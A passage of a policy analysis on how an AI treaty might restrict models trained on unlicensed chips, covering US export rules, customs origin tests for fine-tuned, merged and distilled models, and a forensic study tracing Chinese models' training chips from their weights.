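At a senator's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the repeal announcement and decided that the Commerce Department had only begun the process of repealing the rule. GAO's *B-337935* notes that the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official text of section 734.9 still included paragraph (l)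 that April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the interim rule removed ECCN 4E091. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists section 734.9(l) and the legal definition of "model weights" among the deletions. Even if paragraph (l) had been kept, it would no longer have applied to anything, because it covered only weights classified under 4E091.

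The FDPR for AI chips still applies worldwide, so BIS keeps jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips everywhere, although it no longer requires a licence for every country. BIS does not claim jurisdiction over the models trained on those chips. It states that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how companies would have responded to the rule's provisions on model weights.

The US government has since restricted models without reference to chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June 2026 that required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

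The directive was a surprise partly because BIS had long held that no export takes place when foreigners use a program on an American server without being able to download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this position. A treaty meant to cover online access should state this explicitly and avoid any test that a seller cannot carry out on each customer.

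### An export rule turned into an import rule

American export rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or use. Under section 734.9(l), a Chinese developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights from China to Brazil, but not to send them to the United States, because that is an import.

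The US rule restricts exports, which suits the American aim of keeping powerful models away from rivals. A treaty rule aimed at outsiders has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep the outsiders' models out of the parties' own markets. A drafter can borrow the product scope of section 734.9(l) with few changes, but the treaty rule has to restrict imports and use within the parties' territory instead of exports.

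It also has to bind importers rather than exporters. An exporter of weights is usually the developer and knows which chips it used, which is probably why BIS could leave out the knowledge test. An importer may be a cloud company that has downloaded a file and cannot find out which chips the model was trained on.

The means of pressure also differ. BIS can threaten to cut off a foreign company's American supplies, which is why TSMC obeyed. Parties that already refuse to sell chips to a non-party have much less left to withhold, so they must rely on the value of access to their markets.

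### Which chips, and from what date

A treaty's definition of a restricted model has to specify which chips count, what date applies, how much compute is needed, what share of that compute must have run on controlled chips, how published weights are treated, and what a seller or host must know.

The parties could list chips by name, which is easy to apply but soon out of date. The American list uses performance instead. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

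989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main control in the AI Diffusion Rule applied to chips with a performance score of at least 4,800, and the H100 scored far above that. The rule also controlled chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough, to stop designers from avoiding the control by splitting one large processor into several small ones. A performance test covers new chips automatically, but manufacturers can design products to fall just below its threshold.

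Nvidia built the H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the export limits of October 2022. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and the H800 became a controlled chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. If it bought them before the change, they were uncontrolled at the time but controlled by the time V3 came out.

The treaty therefore needs a date, which could be when the chips were bought, when the model was trained or when it was released. The purchase date is fairest to a developer that followed the rules of the time, but it requires sales records for thousands of chips and exempts old hardware for as long as it keeps running. The training date fits a treaty that limits training, but outsiders must rely on the developer to report it truthfully. The release date is public and easy to check, but a developer could finish a model lawfully and then find that selling it had become unlawful.

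I expect most governments would prefer the training date and would treat public release before the treaty took effect as conclusive proof that a model was old enough.

### How much compute

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations was very high. To see how high, take the rate from DeepSeek-V3's training, about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or a third of an H100's 16-bit peak. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so reaching 10²⁶ would take:

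10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000 chips

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about four and a half years. The table shows the same calculation for two lower thresholds, using the H100 price from Scher and colleagues.

| Threshold in FLOP | Where it comes from | Chips for a 90-day run | Price of the chips | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 380 | $12 million | Above |
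| 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | 3,800 | $120 million | Below |
| 10²⁶ | ECCN 4E091 | 38,000 | $1.2 billion | Below |

For newer Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, an estimate of the training cluster can replace a published token count. If each model took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3, its training would have required about 3,800 H100s for 90 days. Both models would then fall below a 10²⁶ threshold by a factor of ten.

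The result does not depend much on the assumed utilisation. An H100 can do at most about 1,980 trillion operations per second in the faster 8-bit format. If 3,800 of them ran at that speed continuously for 90 days, which no real cluster does, they would complete about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. To cross the American threshold, either developer would have needed a much larger cluster, faster chips or a longer run.

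The compute limit for imported models should be the same as the limit on members' own training. A higher import limit would let inspectors look closely at the few companies that reach it. But if a treaty banned its members from training above 10²⁴ FLOP and admitted outsiders' models up to 10²⁶, outsiders could sell members models trained with up to 100 times the compute that members may use. A lower import limit would also be hard to defend, because it would shut out models that members may freely make.

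The remaining question about quantity is how much of the training must have run on controlled chips. Three answers are possible.

The simplest test is to count any use of controlled chips, which is close to the US concept of an essential component. This test would cover even a model trained almost entirely on uncontrolled hardware and then fine-tuned for an hour on one H100.

A percentage threshold, like the 25 per cent test for American parts, avoids this, but a developer can get under it by adding training on other chips. Suppose a developer does 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on smuggled chips, about the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. If it adds 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on domestic chips, the controlled share falls to 25 per cent and the model just passes, although the developer has used as many smuggled chip-hours as before and has a stronger model.

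A fixed amount of controlled compute seems best, because a developer cannot reduce it by doing extra work on other chips. However, an inspector must measure the work done on each kind of chip separately, which is harder than estimating the total.

### Published weights and what a host must know

Copying the American exemption for published weights would defeat much of the purpose of an import rule. DeepSeek-V3 would be exempt at any threshold, and a developer whose closed model faced a ban could avoid the ban by publishing the model's weights. Downloads are free, however, so keeping an open model out of a market takes less money from its developer than keeping out a closed one. The developer would mainly lose its income from selling access to the model itself. A ban on hosting and commercial use would cut off that income in the parties' markets and could treat open and closed models alike.

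The last choice is how much a seller or host must know to be liable. Section 734.9(l) had no knowledge test, but applying the same standard here would punish a cloud company for facts about a foreign data centre that it could not discover. With an ordinary knowledge test, a host would be liable only if it knew or had good reason to suspect that the model was restricted. That is fairer, but hosts would have little reason to ask which chips a model was trained on unless there was an obvious red flag.

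US practice suggests a way to avoid this problem. BIS can tell a company directly that a foreign-made item falls under the FDPR, and can do so orally if written notice follows within two working days. A treaty could similarly set general criteria and let a designated authority notify hosts about particular models as it identifies them. That would be far quicker than the ozone treaty's procedure for adopting a list, although the authority would still need evidence, and the developer should be able to challenge it.

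Together, these choices might define a restricted model as one that a developer trained after the treaty took effect, using more than 10²⁴ FLOP on chips above a stated performance level that it held or rented without a licence from a party to the treaty. Hosts would have to stop offering the model once an authority had notified them. The definition covers only the model as its developer finished it, so a copy fine-tuned by another company would need a separate clause.

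## Deciding when a modified model keeps its origin

Companies often change an open-weight model before they use it. They fine-tune it on their own documents, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, merge it with another model, or train a new model on its answers. Each result is a derivative model. If a treaty restricted only the original, anybody could evade the restriction with a small change, but if it restricted every derivative, it would cover products whose makers never used a smuggled chip. Customs law has long dealt with a similar problem in classifying goods made in several countries.

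### How customs officials assign a country

Duties, quotas and import bans often depend on where a good comes from, so customs officials must assign each good one country of origin. A good is "wholly obtained" in a country if everything in it comes from there, such as ore mined or wheat grown in that country. If a good contains any foreign material, officials need another test.

Under one test, a good gains a new origin if processing changes its tariff heading in the Harmonized System, the international list of product codes. Wheat has the heading 1001 and wheat flour 1101, so grinding Canadian wheat in Italy makes Italian flour. Under a value-added test, work done in the country must account for a minimum share of the finished good's value, often around 40 per cent. A specified-process rule instead requires a particular step, such as a chemical reaction or the spinning of yarn, to take place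 in the country. Many trade agreements also list operations that never change a good's origin, including packing, sorting and dilution with water.

Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1994 to harmonise their general rules of origin but have never finished doing so. An AI treaty would therefore have to contain its own rules of origin.

Outside its trade agreements, the United States mostly relies on a looser test called substantial transformation. A good gets a new origin when processing turns it into a new article with a different name, character or use. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that imported corks were still corks after a brewer had cleaned, coated and dried them for its bottles.

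### How US customs rulings treat software

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has applied this test to software many times, usually because a company wanted to sell to the federal government, which limits the countries it buys from. CBP has consistently found that software comes from the place where it is compiled, or converted from the source code that programmers write into object code that a computer can run.

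An early ruling for the software company Talend shows that the amount of work in a step matters little to origin. Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Software comes from the place where it's converted into object code* lists the steps that Talend described, with their shares of the workload. Research and the design of the user interface took 20 per cent each, programming 15 per cent, and the "software build", which includes compiling, another 20 per cent. CBP decided that the build determined the software's origin. It reasoned, in a passage that Steptoe quotes, that programming creates components of the software but nothing that a computer can execute.

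Later rulings follow the same pattern:

- In HQ H268858, CBP considered e-Lock, whose engineers compiled Malaysian source code in the United States. The result was American software.
- HQ H301776 concerned security software for mobile devices. Programmers in the United States and Canada wrote new code or modified open-source code, including the Android operating system, and the company compiled it all in Virginia. The many outside authors of Android did not affect the result.
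- HQ H342822, from May 2025, concerned Unifyia, whose source code came from India. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Software* reports that compiling it in the United States again made it American.
- In HQ H349776, about a tool for moving files into Microsoft's cloud, CBP went through the test word by word. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Software Product* explains, compiling changed the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program.

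CBP is much stricter about loading finished software onto a device. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Substantial Transformation of IT Products* (2016) describes a Chinese-made transceiver that did not work until somebody in the United States downloaded German software onto it. The transceiver remained Chinese because CBP does not count downloading as programming. CBP had also refused to give laptops a new origin when a company loaded their operating system and basic firmware in another country, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Downloading an Operating System Does Not Substantially Transform Laptops* (2015).

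By this reasoning, a model's first training is a substantial transformation, since it turns code and text into working weights. CBP would presumably assign the weights to the country where the data centre is. A treaty's restrictions should instead depend on whether the developer used controlled chips without a licence. A model trained on smuggled chips in Malaysia should be as restricted as one trained on smuggled chips in China. For a treaty, a model's "origin" therefore means whether it is restricted, and customs law is useful mainly for deciding how much modification should change that status.

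The compiling rule would be a poor guide to whether a modified model keeps its origin. Companies often convert a downloaded model into a form that runs faster on their own chips, and a lawyer could argue that this conversion is a software build. The best reply is that the downloaded weights already worked before the conversion, whereas source code cannot run until somebody compiles it. But a developer could get around that distinction by shipping the weights in pieces that need assembly.

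### Numerical rules for content and compute

The US limits of 25 and 10 per cent on controlled American parts are called the de minimis rule. If a German machine sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of such parts, the share is 20 per cent, so the machine can go to most countries free of US rules, but not to an embargoed one. For some sensitive items, BIS allows no American content.

The de minimis rule applies to what a product contains, so it suits a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, but most of what the model can do still comes from the original weights. The developer of a distilled model, however, may have used only the original's answers. In that case the model, like the circuit board washed in CFC-113, was made with the restricted thing but does not contain it.

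Money is a bad measure of a model's content, however, and compute is a better one. Published weights are free, so the restricted share of a product based on them would be zero per cent of its value, even if the second company had done very little.

The EU already measures modifications by compute. The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider too. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) says this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

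A modifier that neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. If DeepSeek had published nothing that allowed an estimate, a company modifying V3 would have crossed the threshold at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1 per cent of the compute used to train V3.

In the EU, a low threshold is the cautious choice because crossing it brings duties, whereas in a treaty, crossing it would free the model from a restriction. Companies would then try to exceed the threshold instead of staying below it, and a developer could help its customers by keeping its training compute secret.

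Two other parts of the guidelines would transfer better. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the work took. If another company modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that the new version also has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure, describes crossing it as exceptional, and says the guidelines are not legally binding. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer guidance on modified models and mentions no change to the threshold. Enforcement changed in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

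BIS used similar numbers in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A model based on published weights stayed free of control if the extra training took no more than the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of a benchmark tied to the best published model. A guideline in the rule let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model outside the allied countries if the work took at most 25 per cent of the original operations. Under both provisions, as in the EU, a large modification brought more control.

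### Five modified models

Suppose a restricted model is the starting point for five others:

1. A company fine-tunes it with 1 per cent of the original compute.
2. A company compresses it by storing the weights less precisely.
3. A company merges it with an unrestricted model that took equal compute to train.
4. A company trains it further on uncontrolled chips, with as much compute as the original training.
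5. A company distils it, training a new model from random starting values on its unpublished answers.

In the table, "stays" means the new model is still restricted, and "freed" means it is not. The value-added and de minimis tests use compute instead of money. The row for name, character or use is a prediction because the CBP rulings described above concern code and devices.

| Test | 1% fine-tune | Compressed copy | Merge | Equal further training | Distilled model |
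|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly obtained (any restricted material counts) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Unclear |
| Change of tariff heading | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Value added (at least 40% new) | Stays | Stays | Freed | Freed | Freed |
| Specified process (training from random values) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Freed |
| New name, character or use | Unclear | Stays | Unclear | Freed | Freed |
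| De minimis (stays if over 25% restricted) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Freed |
| EU one-third rule | Stays | Stays | Unclear | Freed | Freed |

The entries in the tariff row are all the same because product codes cannot distinguish one set of weights from another. Any weights shipped on a disc fall under the heading for recorded media, and downloaded weights have no heading.

The compressed copy stays restricted under all seven tests, and none clearly frees the 1 per cent fine-tune. The tests give different results for the model that received as much further training as it had originally. Half of its compute is restricted, which exceeds the 25 per cent de minimis limit, so it stays restricted under that test. The value-added test frees it because that test requires only 40 per cent new work, whereas a 25 per cent de minimis limit requires at least 75 per cent.

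It is unclear how the EU rule treats the merge, because the guidelines do not define what counts as the modification. Averaging two files takes almost no compute, but the merge easily passes the one-third threshold if the other model's training counts as part of the modification. For systemic-risk models, the Commission does add the training compute of all the merged weights to the new model's total.

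This would make merging the cheapest trick available. Simple averaging needs two models of the same shape, and two that developers trained separately usually average into nonsense. But nobody has to mix them equally:

new weights = 0.999 × restricted weights + 0.001 × other weights

The merged model behaves almost exactly like the restricted model, although on paper half of its training compute came from elsewhere. A treaty should therefore treat a merged model as restricted if any of its parent models is restricted.

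Companies can abuse further training in a similar way, but it costs more. A company can run the training program with the adjustments set so small that the model barely changes, and the compute still counts. At DeepSeek's reported costs, using a third as much compute as V3's training would cost about $1.9 million, and using the same amount would cost about $5.6 million. A company might reasonably pay that for access to the treaty countries' markets.

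The test of name, character or use sets no numerical threshold, so the cost of meeting it isn't fixed. Changing a model's name is free, and a company can give a general model a new use by fine-tuning it to write legal contracts. If officials accepted that, meeting the test could cost 1 per cent of the original compute or less, about $56,000 for V3. I think this would be the easiest test to exploit, apart from a compute test that gives full credit for a merge.

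Distillation escapes most of the tests, but it requires training a whole new model. The treatment of the answers matters here. The Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent model, but for systemic-risk models it counts the compute spent on generating unpublished training text, including text that the developer later discards. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the two models are the same size and the new one learns only from the old one's answers, the restricted model therefore accounts for:

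2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 per cent

That is exactly the de minimis limit. If the developer generates ten answers for every one it keeps, the share rises to 20 ÷ 26, or about 77 per cent. Mixing in ordinary text lowers it again. A distilled model could be above or below the limit, depending on details that only its developer knows.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is an example of a large modification to an existing model. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, released it in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), adding that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor states that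 the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

The product also drew the attention of Congress. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and requested documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. In the resulting report, the House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing such derivatives can take months.

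A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining, the large first stage of training. If this is also its share of compute, Anysphere used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the EU threshold. Eight months earlier, the Commission had written that few modifications might meet its threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute budget went on extra training. If the other 15 per cent is Moonshot's original training, Anysphere used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot.

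Suppose Kimi K2.5 were restricted because of the chips it was trained on. Composer 2 would be free of the restriction under the value-added test and the one-third rule, and probably under the test of name, character or use. It would stay restricted under a specified-process rule that requires training from random values. The de minimis rule gives no clear answer for Composer 2, because "roughly a quarter" could be just above or below the general limit of 25 per cent. Composer 2.5, at 15 per cent, would be under that limit but over the stricter limit of 10 per cent.

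All of these figures come from the company that would benefit from a low share. An official could not have calculated any of them before learning that the model had a Chinese base.

A treaty could also reasonably be stricter with derivatives whose makers pay the original developer a fee than with those whose makers pay nothing. Closing markets to a restricted model is supposed to reduce its developer's income, and such fees let the developer keep earning through another company. The House committees note that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

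### How long a restriction should last

A rule under which origin never lapses is simple. Officials would only have to establish that a model descends from a restricted one, and developers could not remove the restriction by training it further, however much compute they used. BIS chose this approach for closed foreign models in the AI Diffusion Rule, explaining that further training on uncontrolled chips would not remove them from US jurisdiction. The effects were limited because BIS had exempted published weights and set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

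A treaty that covers open-weight models from 10²⁴ FLOP upwards would have a much wider effect. A small firm that bought a model for sorting invoices would have to trace every earlier model it was derived from. If any of them was restricted, the firm could not remove the restriction, however much further work it did on the model. If the restriction also passed through distillation, it might apply to almost any new model, because public websites contain plenty of text written by AI models, including restricted ones. The Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic text out of its compute count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

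If a modified model lost its origin too easily, restricted models would return to the market through intermediaries. A developer could set up a company in a treaty country, pay for some fine-tuning and sell the result under a new name. Established AI companies could afford to do this, while a hospital that fine-tuned the same model with a few hundred dollars of compute would still be using a restricted one. The rule would also reward companies for doing more training on restricted models, an odd incentive for a treaty on compute to create.

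A strict limit on members' own training would block some of this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits new training runs and also prohibits further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Freeing DeepSeek-V3 under the one-third rule would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times as much. Even a model just above a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would need more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a company in a member country could not lawfully free any restricted model this way in a single run.

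Drafters could copy another safeguard from EU customs law, under which processing does not give goods a new origin if its purpose was to avoid certain trade measures. This would cover nominal merges and training runs that change nothing, although officials would have to prove that the purpose was avoidance.

I would end the restriction after a set time rather than at a compute threshold. A model made from restricted weights by fine-tuning, compression, merging or further training would stay restricted, whatever the shares of compute, until perhaps two years after the original's release. No company could shorten this period by spending money. By then newer models would usually have taken most of the original's market, so freeing its descendants would weaken the treaty little. Composer 2.5 would remain restricted for that period despite Anysphere's own work on it, which is harsh, but Anysphere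 could choose another base or train its own model. Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

A fixed term would suit a treaty meant to protect companies that comply. It would make less sense for a model that governments consider dangerous, since the danger would not end after two years.

Distilled models need a separate clause. The treaty could restrict a model if its developer knowingly trained it on a restricted model's unpublished answers and those answers made up more than a stated share of the training tokens. The House report describes Chinese developers harvesting answers from American models through fraudulent accounts. A model trained on smuggled chips should stay restricted even if it was also trained on a lawful model's answers.

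## Identifying the training chips from the weights themselves

In 1993 the ozone treaty's experts thought that residue on a washed circuit board might show which solvent had been used, but they knew of no study that had looked for such evidence. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue looked for similar evidence in AI models. He used only published weights to work out which type of chip various models had started on. Six recent models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the Hopper generation of H100s and H800s. Exporters need a US licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported getting one.

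### How the chip affects the starting values

Before training begins, the developer's software gives every parameter a starting value. It takes these values from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model needs billions of values, so the chip splits the job among many threads, which are small streams of work that run side by side. Each thread has its own list of numbers, fixed by the seed. The threads take turns filling one position each, then start again with the first thread. In the table below, a1 is the first number on thread a's list, a2 the second, and so on.

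| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | a1 | b1 | c1 | a2 | b2 | c2 | a3 | b3 |
| Four threads | a1 | b1 | c1 | d1 | a2 | b2 | c2 | d2 |

The two rows agree only in the first three positions. After that, the same numbers turn up in different places.

On a real chip the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch, the software DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads per core when it fills a large enough block of weights. That gives three layouts:

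- 132 cores and 270,336 threads for Hopper chips (the H100 SXM, H200 and H800);
- 148 cores and 303,104 threads for the Blackwell B200 and B300;
- 152 cores and 311,296 threads for the Blackwell GB200 and GB300.

If an H100 and a B200 each filled a block of a billion weights from the same seed in this way, only the first 270,336 weights would match, which is less than 0.03 per cent of the block.

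Training then changes most of the values, but some only slightly. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for a token that never appears in the training text barely changes. Other weights move further but keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. An investigator can't read the number of threads directly from these traces, but can try seeds and layouts until a combination reproduces them.

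### The search and the meaning of sigma

DePue's search worked roughly as follows:

1. Pick out weights that are likely to have kept a trace of their starting values.
2. Choose a seed and a number of cores, generate the starting values they would have produced, and compare these with the published weights.
3. Repeat this for other combinations, about 6 trillion in all, and keep the best match.
4. Test that match, without adjusting it, on weights that the search did not use.

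The strength of a match is given in sigma, or standard deviations, which measure how far a result lies from what random variation would normally produce. For a simple correlation between two lists of numbers:

sigma ≈ correlation × √(number of weights compared)

A correlation of 0.01 is too faint to see on a graph, but over 25 million weights it is a 50-sigma result. A near-perfect match over 1.92 million weights is a result of about 1,385 sigma. A faint trace spread over many weights can therefore be as convincing as a few well-preserved rows.

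A search this large will also produce some strong matches by chance. A random comparison exceeds 7 sigma about once in 800 billion tries, so 6 trillion tries should yield seven or eight such matches. Only about one search in 270 would produce a chance match above 8 sigma. Unemployment Labs expects the strongest chance match to be about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reports reached 20 sigma.

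Scores like these rule out coincidence, but not other causes of the same pattern. A score of 1,385 sigma is no better than one of 49 sigma at showing that only a Blackwell chip could have produced the layout.

### Checks on known models and real chips

DePue tried the method on 24 models whose developers had publicly said what hardware they used, and its results matched their statements every time. One of the models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training. Its weights matched the 152-core layout.

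The method detects only the chips that created a model's starting values, which may differ from the chips that trained it. These checks partly address that gap, because developers usually disclose the chips they trained on. If they often started a model on one type of chip and trained it on another, the method's result should have contradicted the disclosure in some of the 24 cases. But these developers were open about their hardware, and one with something to hide might behave differently.

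Twenty-four cases is also a small sample. A method that was wrong 12 per cent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in twenty attempts. More test cases would help, but few developers say which chips they trained on, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026.

The most direct check was to regenerate the starting values on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99. Of those 461 rows, 445 were identical in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce the values. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from Moonshot's Kimi K3. DePue did not report such a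 test for the other four models.

DePue found one alternative explanation, which is that a specially configured AMD MI300X can also produce both Blackwell layouts. Nvidia and AMD chips do one of the calculations slightly differently, so DePue looked at 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which the two makes give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia in 363 cases and AMD in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Owen notes that DePue still considers AMD very unlikely for those models, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Whether the chips were Nvidia or AMD may matter little to a treaty, since the MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China and would probably be controlled too.

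### Which models matched which chips

All four developers moved from Hopper to Blackwell, according to Unemployment Labs.

| Developer | Latest model before the change, matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
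| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six Blackwell models may come from only five large training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be Kimi K3 with further training.

Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, matches Hopper because Moonshot built it on older weights, but a small part matches the Blackwell B200 or B300. Under a treaty that counted any use of controlled chips, that small part could be enough to restrict the model. Under a rule based on a fixed amount of controlled compute, officials couldn't tell from the size of that part whether the model had passed the limit, because the size doesn't show how much computation the Blackwell chips did. The case also suggests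 that a modified model can keep traces of its parent, so a match in a fine-tuned model may reveal only which chips the original developer used, not which chips the company that modified it used.

Other Chinese developers do not seem to have switched. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The result for Zhipu is a little surprising, because Hugging Face names it the only notable developer whose documents record training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhipu may have used different chips for different models, or started a model on one type and trained it on the other.

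The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in the weights. That is consistent with Meituan's account but does not confirm it, since any traces might not have survived. The lack of a trace also does not show which chips Meituan used.

### Estimating the size of the clusters

The traces show which type of chip was used but not how many. To estimate the number, DePue calculated each model's training compute by the usual rule of thumb and divided it by what one chip could do in two to three months at 35 per cent of its peak speed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue assumed a shorter run of six to eight weeks.

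| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The five clusters together would cost more than half a billion dollars at about $70,000 per chip, a price DePue derived from a press report on a Malaysian data centre.

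The estimates are much less certain than the chip types. Four days after publication, Antipov gave higher figures, possibly from a revised version: about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12,000 (range 7,000 to 22,000) for the five runs together. DePue has little confidence in the numbers because the companies have not published enough for an exact calculation. The estimates also assume that the chips that created the starting values did all the training, so they can't be used as evidence for that.

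Even rough figures can be enough when the threshold is low. A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 per cent of that speed, the number of chips needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 75 days is:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.35 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 6.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 200 chips

All five best estimates are well above 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the parameter and token counts are about right, an official could be fairly sure that each run passed that threshold without knowing the cluster's size. Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would depend on the details.

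### What a match leaves open

A developer can create the starting values on one machine and train the model on others, or use several types of chip during the run. DePue's study therefore treats a Blackwell match as evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. DePue's announcement on social media went further, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026). PC Format itself described the evidence as circumstantial. Officials should rely on the study's wording rather than the announcement's.

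A match also does not show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access to them. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. The investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". That was a fair description then, but BIS restricted such rentals to Chinese companies later that month. All six models came out before the change, so even proof that they were trained on Blackwell chips would not prove a breach of US law. White House officials have made more specific accusations about Moonshot's and DeepSeek's chips, but those are based on other evidence.

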